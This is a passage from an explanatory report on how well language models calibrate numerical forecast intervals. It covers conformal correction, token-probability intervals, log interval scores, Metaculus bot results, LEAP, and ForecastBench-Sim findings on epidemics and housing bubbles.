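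The proportional version keeps wide intervals wider than narrow ones, which helps only if the model's widths reflect how much it knows. Renda and colleagues found only a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy. FermiEval's version adds the same number of powers of ten to every interval, so it makes the intervals too wide on easy questions and can leave them too narrow on hard ones.

### What the guarantee leaves out

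The guarantee applies only to the average over all questions, which can hide poor coverage in some groups, as it did for Hamill's forecaster. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

No refinement of the method can remove this limit entirely. Earlier mathematicians had proved that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee coverage for every individual case only if its intervals are infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues showed that even a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, requires intervals essentially as wide as 99.5% intervals for the whole population.

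A user who knows which groups matter can calibrate each one separately, but at the 99% level FermiEval's 500 questions would be enough for at most five groups.

Corrected intervals can also miss the true value mostly on one side, as they did for German electricity prices. Language models run this risk too. On the US health questions in the study by Hobor and colleagues, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. Romano and colleagues describe a variant of the correction that calibrates the two ends of the interval separately and gives a guarantee for each.

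The guarantee also fails to hold when the new questions differ from those used for calibration. If a company calibrates a model on general knowledge and then asks it about tax law, the errors measured during calibration may be smaller than those on tax law. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose giving more weight to past questions that resemble the new ones. They train a classifier to distinguish past questions from new ones and use its output to set the weights. This doesn't require answers to the new questions, but it assumes that similar questions produce similar errors. In their tests on exam questions from different subjects, coverage was more reliable than with the standard method.

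Even a change in a model's settings after calibration can make its uncertainty estimates unreliable. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions. They used conformal prediction, which returned a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They kept the models and questions the same but varied the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more even or more concentrated, and the numerical precision at which a computer stores the model. When the settings matched those used for calibration, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, that rate averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%.

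Those figures apply to use at a low temperature, where most of the failures occurred. Other mismatches did little harm, and some raised coverage. The method also used the models' probabilities directly, and temperature changes those, so intervals that a model writes out may be less sensitive to it. But a customer may not know when a provider changes such settings, so anyone who relies on a correction should keep testing it on new questions with known answers, and recalibrate after every change of model.

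### Intervals from token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues also tried a method that needs no answered questions. A language model writes text in pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to reply with only a whole number and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then collected numbers, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed the target level.

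The resulting sets contained the answer much more often than the intervals the model wrote out. Coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% level, from 59% to 89% at 95%, and from 64% to 90% at 99%. But the interval score at 90% got worse, from 27.9 to 33.3.

Both results can be true because coverage only counts misses, while the score also penalizes width and the size of each miss. The two measures also used different ranges. If the set was 5, 6, 7 and 20, the answer counted as covered only if it was one of those four numbers. The researchers calculated the score from the whole interval between 5 and 20, so a single stray number could add a lot of width.

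An invented example shows how the balance changes with the level. Suppose the written intervals are 3 powers of ten wide and four in ten miss by 3 powers of ten, while the token intervals are 20 powers of ten wide and one in ten misses by 6. The table shows the scores these intervals would receive alongside GPT-4o-mini's actual scores.

| Level | Written, example | Written, actual | Token, example | Token, actual |
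|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 27.9 | 32 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 51 | 55.6 | 44 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 243 | 237.6 | 140 | 191.0 |

At the 90% level, the wide intervals score worse because their extra width adds more penalty than they avoid by missing less often. At higher levels each miss is penalized more heavily, so the wide intervals score better. The conformal correction scored better than both methods at all three levels (20.8, 42.7 and 109.0 for GPT-4o-mini), so the token method is useful mainly to someone who has no questions with known answers. The token method also has no guarantee, and it works only if the provider reveals enough token probabilities, which only GPT-4o-mini's provider did among the three main models.

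### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Conformal prediction works regardless of why the intervals are too narrow. Understanding the cause might lead to a fix that doesn't require a set of questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model can infer a reasonable distribution for the answer, but each time it replies, it uses only a slice of that distribution and treats the slice as the whole. They call this a perception tunnel.

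Let β be the share of the distribution inside the slice. The slice runs from level I to level I + β, where I is random and differs from one reply to the next. A model asked for an interval with coverage 1 − α gives the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the slice. In the full distribution, the levels of these two ends are

lower end = I + β × α/2

upper end = I + β × (1 − α/2)

The true coverage is β × (1 − α), so it approaches β as the requested level approaches 100% and can't go higher. With a slice of 66%, the predictions are close to the results for GPT-4o-mini.

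| Requested | Predicted coverage | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | not tested |
| 90% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 63% | 59% |
| 99% | 65% | 64% |
| 99.8% | 66% | similar plateau |

This agreement is weak evidence because β was chosen to fit the plateau, and with 500 questions each observed figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A flat line at 62% would fit equally well. The slice would also have to be a different size for other models and questions, between 9% and 46% to match the results of Hobor and colleagues.

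If the hypothesis is right, repeated answers can recover the missing tails. A user asks the same question many times, then takes the α/2 quantile of all the lower ends and the 1 − α/2 quantile of all the upper ends. For a 90% interval (α = 10%) and a 66% slice, the lower ends are spread evenly between levels 3.3% and 37.3% of the full distribution. Their 5% quantile is therefore at level 3.3% + 0.05 × 34% = 5%, where a 90% interval should start. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for a slice of any size. Averaging the ends would not work, because in this example the average lower end is at about the 20% level and the average upper end is at about the 80% level.

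They did not test pooling, and they skipped a related method of repeated sampling because of its cost. A 99% interval depends on the 0.5% quantile of the lower ends, which takes hundreds of replies to estimate. Pooling also can't correct an error that all the replies share, such as an underestimate of how common high blood pressure is.

Several experiments could distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. The simplest is to ask for 50% intervals. These would contain the answer 33% of the time if the model gives a 66% slice, but about 60% of the time if it gives much the same range whatever level is requested. Another experiment is to repeat a question. Because the slice moves as a unit, a reply with an unusually high lower end should also have a high upper end. If the replies barely vary and still miss the answer, the random slice can't be the reason.

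Researchers could also look for the wider distribution inside the model. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small programs to read a language model's internal activity just before it continued a series of numbers. These programs recovered the quantiles of the numbers the model would produce if sampled many times. If similar readings on Fermi questions gave a much wider range than the model's written interval, that would support the hypothesis. GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities already suggest something like this, but the comparison is imperfect because the model could reason briefly before writing an interval but not before giving a single number.

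That difference matters because reasoning may itself cause overconfidence. Epstein and colleagues suggest in an appendix that a model becomes too sure once it has committed to one line of reasoning. Pooling answers from different lines of reasoning should help under this explanation too, so successful pooling wouldn't show which explanation is right. The newer results count somewhat against this one, because Hobor and colleagues found comparable overconfidence in two models that did no extended reasoning.

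Another possibility is that models favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how likely each of four competing answers was to be right. The four percentages should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged 135% to 243% when a user had supplied the answers, and 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. The probability that an answer is right shouldn't depend on who proposed it. Researchers could apply the same test to intervals by showing a model its own range as if a user had written it, then asking for the probability that the range contains the true value.

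## Language models forecasting future quantities

Forecasts of future quantities test a language model's ranges more cleanly than questions about known quantities, whose answers may have been in its training data. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the end of every model's documented training data. One question was how far the world's silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025.

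The models gave 90% intervals in three settings. In the first they had only the question, and in the second they also had a short background passage. In the third they could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles any number of times before answering. The instructions for this setting described the model as "a calibrated forecasting assistant" and called for wide intervals if it found nothing relevant. All 11 models were still overconfident. The table shows the results with search for eight of them.

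| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Misses, compared with the stated 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 2.1 times as many |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 3.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 3.9 |

Even if the 1,000 questions were independent, each figure would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, although they are clearly overconfident.

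### The log interval score

The ordinary interval score is in the units of the quantity being forecast, so when some answers are in single digits and others are in the millions, the average score can depend almost entirely on the questions with large answers. For a 90% interval with an upper end of 1 million, an outcome of 1.1 million adds 2 million to the score. For one with an upper end of 5, an outcome of 5.5 adds only 10, although both outcomes are 10% above the upper end.

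Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the outcome and both ends of the interval before scoring. For a 90% interval from l to u and an outcome y,

log interval score = ln(u/l) if y lies inside

log interval score = ln(u/l) + 20 × ln(y/u) if y is above u

log interval score = ln(u/l) + 20 × ln(l/y) if y is below l

An outcome twice the upper end adds 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, to the score, whether the upper end was 5 or 5 million. Logarithms keep numbers in the same order, so the logarithm of the 95% quantile is the 95% quantile of the logarithms. The score is therefore still proper, meaning that a forecaster does best by stating the ends it believes in.

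The transform changes how much different misses count. An outcome ten times the upper end of the interval adds 46.1 to the score, 3.3 times as much as an outcome twice the upper end. On the ordinary scale, it would add nine times as much. An outcome below the interval also adds more than one the same distance above it. If the interval is 50 to 150, an outcome of 10 adds 32.2 and an outcome of 190 adds 4.7, though both are 40 outside the interval. A hospital that loses money or lives for each patient without a bed should be wary of this score, because it gives relatively little weight to the very large outcomes that would hurt the hospital most.

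Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, and Qin and Andriushchenko give no rule for them. Zero is often a sensible lower end, for example for the number of deaths in a future storm, but the formula makes such an interval infinitely wide. Dropping these cases or replacing zero with a small number would change the average. Forecasters of counts sometimes add 1 to every value before taking logarithms. This solves the problem for zero but not for quantities such as profits, which can be far below zero.

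### Lower coverage with a better score

GPT-5.1 had a better log interval score than GPT-5.4 but slightly lower coverage. The difference in coverage was seven questions in 1,000, so it could easily be luck.

Qin and Andriushchenko credit GPT-5.1 with concentrating its intervals around plausible outcomes instead of widening them, but smaller misses probably explain more of its score. GPT-5.4 had an average score of 7.32, and its intervals missed the outcome on 24.7% of questions. To improve that average by 1 point by narrowing its intervals alone, a model would have to make the ratio of upper to lower end 2.7 times smaller on every question. It could gain the same point by typically missing by a factor of 2.45 instead of 3.

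An average of 7.32 is also very poor. A calibrated forecaster with bell-shaped errors on the log scale would score that badly only if the upper ends of its intervals were more than 300 times the lower ends. A few enormous misses are a more likely cause, and confusion over units could produce them. If a model answers in thousands when the answer key is in single units, its answer is off by a factor of about 1,000, which adds 138 to the score for that question. Errors like this on 3% of questions, whether in the model's answers or in the key, would add 4 points to the average.

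### Large quantities and hard questions

Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10. For outcomes above 100,000, most models' intervals contained less than 65%, and several models' intervals contained less than 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle to judge scale, but unit errors could also explain the pattern.

Some of the decline may come from sorting the questions by their outcomes. A forecaster might give a 90% interval of 50,000 to 90,000 on ten questions, with nine outcomes falling inside it and the tenth at 120,000. The nine hits go into the group below 100,000 and the miss goes into the group above it, where the forecaster looks overconfident despite being perfectly calibrated. Sorting by the size of the forecast would avoid this. It is also the only sorting a user can do before knowing the outcome.

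Coverage also fell as the number of searches rose, from about 86% after one search to 65% after five. Qin and Andriushchenko think that harder questions lead models to search more. That is plausible, but the figures pool all the models, and the less calibrated ones may search more often. Either way, a high number of searches is a useful warning sign that a user can see before acting. Users could also keep separate records for forecasts that took one search and forecasts that took five.

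The models gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but not wide enough to maintain coverage. The evidence for this widening is weaker than it looks because Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value. An unexpectedly small outcome therefore inflates both measures, which by itself creates some correlation between them.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) provides better support. It compares model forecasts with the effects reported in economists' studies. Forecasts with wider intervals generally had larger absolute errors here too. For five models, the 80% intervals contained the reported effect between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is statistically consistent with 80%. For GPT-5.1, they did so only 65.3% of the time.

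GPT-5.1 was one of the best models on the news questions and the worst on the economic ones, so a model's good record on one kind of question is a poor guide to its performance on another. The economic intervals may have been easier to get right because they were 80% intervals, which depend less on the tails than the 90% intervals used for the news questions, and because effect sizes in economic studies probably vary less than numbers in the news.

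### Search, effort and the wording of the request

Search access helped the open-weight models most, especially GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. The leading models gained less, and some may have gained nothing. The next table shows coverage and the log interval score for four models given the background passage but no search access, at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
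|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% / 7.43 | 78.4% / 6.97 | 76.0% / 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% / 7.45 | 69.7% / 7.05 | 72.6% / 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% / 8.35 | 71.4% / 8.12 | 72.7% / 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% / 8.62 | – | 65.0% / 8.29 |

With search, GPT-5.1's coverage is 74.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 68.0%, each lower than any of that model's three figures without search. The differences are small enough to be chance. If the decline is real, it may be because models stay too close to recent figures they find.

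Coverage was higher with more effort for every model except GPT-5.1, but only Claude Opus 4.5's gain of 7 points is clearly too large to be due to chance. Hobor and colleagues found no significant effect of effort on coverage for known statistics. More effort therefore seems to be an unpredictable and at best partial remedy.

Naming a confidence level in the request was a simpler way to improve the intervals. When the request didn't mention a level, GPT-5.4's intervals contained 68.2% of outcomes and scored 11.44. When the request specified 90%, coverage rose to 75.3% and the score improved to 7.32. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by similar amounts. Models also widened their intervals when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 95% instead of 80%, which the models in FermiEval hardly did. But the gap between stated and actual coverage grew with the requested level, so asking for 95% intervals doesn't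 reliably produce 90% coverage.

### Weaknesses of the test

Many of the questions share causes, such as a rally in metal prices or a change in trade policy, which makes the ranking of models even less certain. But shared causes can't plausibly explain the overconfidence. The observed coverage of 79.1% would be consistent with a true coverage of 90% only if the questions provided no more information than about 29 independent ones.

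Software wrote the questions and extracted the answers from news articles, so some of the answers are probably wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained 79.1% of the extracted answers. If they really contained 90% of the true values, about 12% of the extracted answers would have to be wrong. Even with that error rate, DeepSeek v3.2's intervals would have contained only about 70% of the correct answers.

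Other flaws make the test too easy. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer by recalling a fact, but two of their three published examples appear to be such questions. One asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, a figure they set at $300 billion in November 2024. Another asks for the death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash, which investigators had put at 260 by July. A model that can recall such a fact can give a very narrow interval and be right, so coverage on genuine forecasts may be lower than the published figures.

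The test also uses a single interval for each question. The published coverage doesn't separate outcomes above the interval from those below it, so someone who needs the 95% quantile can't tell how often outcomes exceed it. And there is no reference forecast, such as last year's figure with a range based on past changes, to show whether a simple method would have done better.

All 11 models date from April 2026 or earlier. Newer versions generally had better coverage than older ones in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, so current models may well do better than those in the table. A user should measure a model's coverage on recent questions before relying on its intervals, and can then correct them with the conformal method.

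### Forecasting skill and calibration

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as human experts. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems (bots) compete with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

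For a yes/no question, the points are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what actually happened. A lead of 20.03 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability 22% higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points means 0.3% higher. The p-value of 0.935 for the smaller lead implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so that result is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

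This score is a version of the logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence heavily, so the bots can't have been wildly overconfident. But greater accuracy can make up for moderate overconfidence. For example, professionals might make errors with a standard deviation of 10 on a numerical question and state that figure correctly. A bot whose errors have a standard deviation of 8.5, but which states 5.9, would get practically the same expected score. Its 90% intervals would contain the outcome only 75% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4's did on the news questions. A tie with professionals therefore doesn't show whether the bots' ranges are calibrated.

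Pooling may also make the team better calibrated than its members, a benefit that a user who asks one model once does not get. For numerical questions, Metaculus averages the distributions of everyone on a team, and the average is wider than a typical member's distribution whenever the members disagree. If each bot states a standard deviation of 6 and their central forecasts have a standard deviation of 8, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²), or 10.

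Choosing a team's bots carefully matters more than having many of them. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. Individual bots were weaker than the best team, and Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Metaculus rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's permitted range, which keeps the bots' worst errors from lowering their scores.

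### Ranges built from separate pieces of evidence

Another approach is to compute the uncertainty outside the model instead of asking the model for it. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model looks at each piece of evidence without seeing the others and reports what value the evidence implies. Ordinary software then combines the values into a distribution.

For a numerical forecast, the software starts from a normal distribution based on recent history where there is one, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Each piece of evidence i contributes a value μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. The final standard deviation σ and mean μ are given by

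1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²

μ = σ² × (μ₀/σ₀² + μ₁/σ₁² + … + μₙ/σₙ²)

Precise evidence thus gets more weight, and each additional piece narrows the result. A fixed table, not the model, sets the σᵢ. They start at 8% of the quantity's scale for a direct measurement and 18% for an indirect sign, with adjustments for the source's quality and age.

Chen and colleagues give an example that forecasts the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026. The software started from $250.74 with a standard deviation of $7.52, based on the highs of the seven latest available days. It discarded an analyst's target of $190 because that was more than four standard deviations away. It then used the other evidence to update the forecast to $250.16 with a standard deviation of $5.70, which gives an 80% interval of $242.8 to $257.5. When asked to forecast from all the evidence at once, the model gave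 $249.0 and an interval of $245.5 to $253.5. Both intervals contained the actual high of $249.41, but the model's own interval was about half as wide and centred closer to the actual high.

This case shows where the width comes from, though one case can't show which method is better. The starting standard deviation is exactly 3% of the starting price, which suggests it came from a fixed rule rather than from how much the price had been moving. The previous day's high is also used twice, in the starting distribution and again as evidence. Without the second use, the final standard deviation would have been about $6.40.

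The method's formula treats every piece of evidence as independent, so five articles that quote one report would wrongly narrow the range as much as five separate reports. The software therefore groups evidence by original source and keeps one piece from each group. When Chen and colleagues turned this step off, expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.088 to 0.158.

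With the step on, LEAP's calibration error was roughly half the 0.184 measured when the model was asked directly for a forecast. A related measure of overconfidence fell from 0.317 to 0.150. Both comparisons used one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 60 tasks, which is very few for measuring calibration. If the tasks were split into five equal groups by confidence, even a perfectly calibrated system would typically show an error of around 0.1 by chance.

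Those two measures concern the probability given to the favoured option in a multiple-choice question. Only 52 of the 347 tasks in the full test required a numerical answer. For these, Chen and colleagues divided the CRPS by the size of the true value and capped the result at 1. LEAP improved the average for all five models, from 0.541 to 0.020 for GPT-5.4-mini but only from 0.259 to 0.258 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

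The largest of these gains may have little to do with calibration. GPT-5.4-mini's direct forecasts averaged 0.541, so they must often have been wrong by a large fraction of the true value. Ranges that were only somewhat too narrow wouldn't cause that. In a separate test with the agent program DeerFlow, the direct forecasts scored exactly 1.0000, the worst possible result on every task, so they may have been missing or in the wrong units. Chen and colleagues don't report how often LEAP's intervals contained the outcome. With 52 tasks, they could have measured the coverage of an 80% interval only to within about 11 percentage points.

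## Epidemics, housing bubbles and hyperinflation

On questions about the news, newer language models generally gave better ranges than older ones. They may do worse on quantities that grow faster and faster and then turn, such as the number of cases in an epidemic or house prices in a bubble. People who plan hospital beds or lend against houses need forecasts most at those times.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models' forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, collect taxes and fight wars. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, how much gold a civilization will have at turn 240, giving the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. The game then continues, so the researchers can score the forecast at once, and no model can have seen the outcome in training.

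In a companion study from May 2026, the same three researchers gave up to 30 models these questions and several sets of real and simulated time series to find out whether more capable models give better quantiles.

### Capability and accuracy

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Models score higher if they do better on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The main group of models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo at 114 to Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.

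To compare the index with accuracy, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. Let n be the number of models and d the difference between a model's rank on the index and its rank on accuracy. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the index and 2, 1, 4 and 3 on accuracy, the sum of d² is 4 and ρ is 0.6. With 28 models and no real relationship, ρ would still be above 0.37 or below −0.37 about one time in twenty.

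In the game, more capable models forecast better 30 turns ahead (ρ = +0.67) but worse 210 turns ahead (ρ = −0.42), with accuracy measured by CRPS, which scores the whole forecast distribution. Many of the 28 models are closely related, so they amount to fewer than 28 independent data points. The long-range result held when the researchers grouped the models into 16 release families and picked one from each at random, 10,000 times. The correlation was negative every time, with a median of −0.61.

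The effect was strongest for quantities that often collapse.

| Quantity | How often it falls | ρ, 210 turns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in the treasury | Drops over 40% from its peak in 91% of games | −0.46 |
| Territory | Declines in 35–48% of games | −0.36 |
| Population | Declines in 35–48% of games | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | Declines in 35–48% of games | −0.10 |
| Overall score | Rarely declines for long | +0.12 |
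| Technologies known | Cannot fall | +0.22 |

Only the treasury figure is clearly too large to be luck on its own, though the signs all fit the pattern.

### One forecast, two verdicts

The CRPS is an average of pinball losses at different quantiles, so an evaluator can see which quantiles cause a bad score. Here, the more capable models had a higher pinball loss at the 90% quantile. They tended to set that quantile higher than weaker models did, but set the 10% quantile at about the same level.

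A hypothetical outbreak shows how this affects different scores. Suppose daily cases are equally likely to peak at 200 or at 1,000. Forecaster A gives a 70% chance of 200 and a 30% chance of 1,000. Forecaster B gives 200 and 10,000 a 50% chance each.

| Expected score (lower is better) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, "more than 500 cases?" | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, "more than 5,000 cases?" | 0 | 0.25 |
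| Pinball loss, 10% quantile | 40 | 40 |
| Pinball loss, 90% quantile | 40 | 940 |
| CRPS | 232 | 2,450 |

B gives exactly the right probability of passing 500 cases and scores better than A on that question. But B also gives a 50% chance of passing each of 2,000, 5,000 and 9,000 cases, all of which are impossible. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores at all of these thresholds, so B's score is ten times worse than A's.

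The models' results diverged in the same way. On yes/no questions about the same games, more capable models tended to be more accurate (correlation +0.45). The researchers also converted the five quantiles into a probability that the outcome would exceed its usual (median) value, so that both scores applied to identical forecasts. For the four quantities that often decline, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.51 by the CRPS.

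They repeated the comparison on historical measles counts with nine thresholds, from a level that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% did. More capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold but worse CRPS. The worse CRPS must therefore come mainly from thresholds higher than nearly all the outcomes, where B also goes wrong. Most tests of language-model forecasting, including ForecastBench, use yes/no questions, so they can miss this fault.

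For the four declining quantities at the longest range, only 61% of outcomes fell below the average model's 90% quantile, and for measles 16 weeks ahead only 21% did, so the upper quantiles were not generally too high. More capable models came closer to 90% in both cases but had worse scores, which is possible if a minority of their forecasts were far too high. On measles, five models had an average CRPS of more than 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, while three Mistral models scored around 400 at 16 weeks.

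The researchers argue against removing these overshoots because they are the failure the work was meant to measure. That is fair when judging the models, but a user can easily reject a forecast of more cases than a state has people, and the study doesn't establish how much of the effect would remain without such forecasts.

### Fast growth, size and post-training

To find the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics with a standard model. Each day,

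new infections = β × S × I / N

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, N the population and β the transmission rate. Infections grow almost exponentially at first. They later slow as S shrinks, or when a simulated intervention cuts β by 30% to 70%. The language models received 60 days of counts from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 across 27 models.

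The researchers also generated comparison series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash. For these, the correlation was +0.61 across 30 models, and +0.70 in a version where the fall was permanent, so a crash alone evidently doesn't cause the problem. The researchers did not test rapid growth without a reversal, so we can't tell from their results whether the reversal is necessary.

Extrapolating exponential growth can easily produce large errors. A count of 100 cases a day that doubles every ten days would reach 210 million a day after 210 days, but the largest simulated population was one million. A straight line drawn through the first 60 days would predict far fewer cases.

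A model's index score reflects many things, so the researchers also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Two had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and two had 405 billion. At each size, one version had only basic training on text and the other also had post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each version continued each of 100 series of bare numbers ten times. The table shows the median CRPS at 210 days.

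| Version | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, basic training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, with post-training | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, basic training | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, with post-training | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was far worse than either alone. Post-training raised the smaller model's CRPS at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics, so the median understates the problem for that model. For the larger model, the share was 63%. The plain averages are useless because the largest was about 4 × 10⁵⁴ cases.

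This test is the study's best evidence that capability itself matters, because it varies size and training directly. But it covers only one family of models, and Meta's post-training combines several steps that outsiders cannot separate. The models also had to continue a bare list of numbers, which is an odd way to use an assistant, and were not asked for quantiles.

### Objections to the May study

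The researchers found the same pattern in 60 series of COVID-19 cases from different countries (ρ = −0.49), house prices in 19 metropolitan areas and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. They chose these examples because the trend had already turned. A forecaster who expects growth to continue will score badly on a collection of booms that ended, even if most booms last longer.

They addressed this using measles data from US states before the vaccine. They took every season from 1928 to 1962 that had enough data and a peak above 50 cases, which gave 1,339 series. The correlation was −0.41 at 20 weeks. Without the three Mistral models it shrinks to −0.22, which could easily be due to chance. Some selection also remains, because the starting points were chosen by looking at the complete season and picking a date before the peak, as Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a later paper also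 titled *ForecastBench-Sim*. During an actual season, health officials don't know whether the peak is still ahead.

Influenza did not fit the pattern. The May study found no clear relationship between capability and accuracy for it, although flu cases also rise quickly and then fall. With fewer than 30 models, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every epidemic triggers the problem.

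Another objection is that the models saw only unlabelled numbers, whereas an analyst would say what the numbers were, and a model told that they describe an epidemic should predict a peak. In tests, naming the domain reversed the effect for COVID-19 and weakened it for housing, measles and the simulated epidemics, but did not change it for hyperinflation. The COVID-19 result may partly reflect memorization, since a model given the disease and the country could draw on training data about how the wave ended.

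When the researchers asked four models what was happening to each country's economy in the period before the forecast, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers, so ignorance can't explain the hyperinflation result. Some models mentioned that the trend might turn while working on a forecast, then discarded the idea. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between what models know and what they state on other forecasting questions. Small programs trained to read a model's internal activity produced better-calibrated forecasts than the ones the model stated.

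The time-series tests also ran nearly all the models at their lowest reasoning setting, which might have handicapped the strongest ones. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 more time to reason on a smaller set of measles seasons. At 16 and 20 weeks, no model's CRPS changed by more than about 5%, and the correlation moved by less than 0.03. In the game, the long-range correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned by default. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem, though three models are a small sample.

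### Newer models

The strongest reason for doubt is the larger test that Lee and colleagues published in November 2026. It covered 24 models with index scores up to 162.5. They replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same starting point, so they could compare each forecast with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single outcome. More capable models now gave better quantiles in all three simulations, with correlations of +0.59 in Freeciv, +0.75 in an epidemic simulator and +0.82 in a city-building game.

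The shorter range of the new Freeciv questions doesn't explain the change. They went up to 150 turns ahead, and capability helped at every range, whereas the May study found −0.36 at 150 turns. But the new test also used different models and many different quantities, and it put up to 20 questions in one prompt. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. In the epidemic simulator, the reports also described the disease and a region of only 5,000 people, so a model had good reason not to extrapolate to absurd numbers.

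Models have also improved since the May study. The best one it tested scored 155 on the index, while the best public model of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174. Epoch AI estimates recent progress at 14 points a year, so the gap represents more than a year of development. A planner should not assume that today's best models are worse at this than weaker ones.

Planners also can't assume that the models' upper quantiles are right. In the November test, Freeciv outcomes at 150 turns exceeded the models' 75% quantile 55.8% of the time, compared with at most 25% for a calibrated forecast. For measles at 20 weeks, the figure was 82.3%, and all 28 models in that comparison were above 25%. Choosing starting dates before known peaks probably inflated the measles figure. Telling the models that the numbers were measles cases did not help. On a matched subset, the rate was 91.8% when they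 were told and 85.5% when they were not.

Simple methods remain hard to beat. In Freeciv, a forecast that just added the changes seen in other games had an average excess score of 0.070, against 0.402 for the best language model. But it used replays of those games, which the models were not given. The comparison is fairer in the epidemic simulator, where the standard epidemic equations were applied to the same report the models received. With no vaccination, the equations beat 17 of the 24 models.

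### Hospital beds and home loans

Whether a high upper quantile does harm depends on what its user stands to lose. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to require 200 or 1,000 hospital beds. If each unneeded bed costs $1,000 and each missing one $9,000, the planner should prepare for the 90% quantile, which is 1,000 beds.

| Beds prepared | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 200 | $3.6 million |
| 500 | $2.4 million |
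| 1,000 (correct) | $0.4 million |
| 2,000 | $1.4 million |
| 3,000 | $2.4 million |
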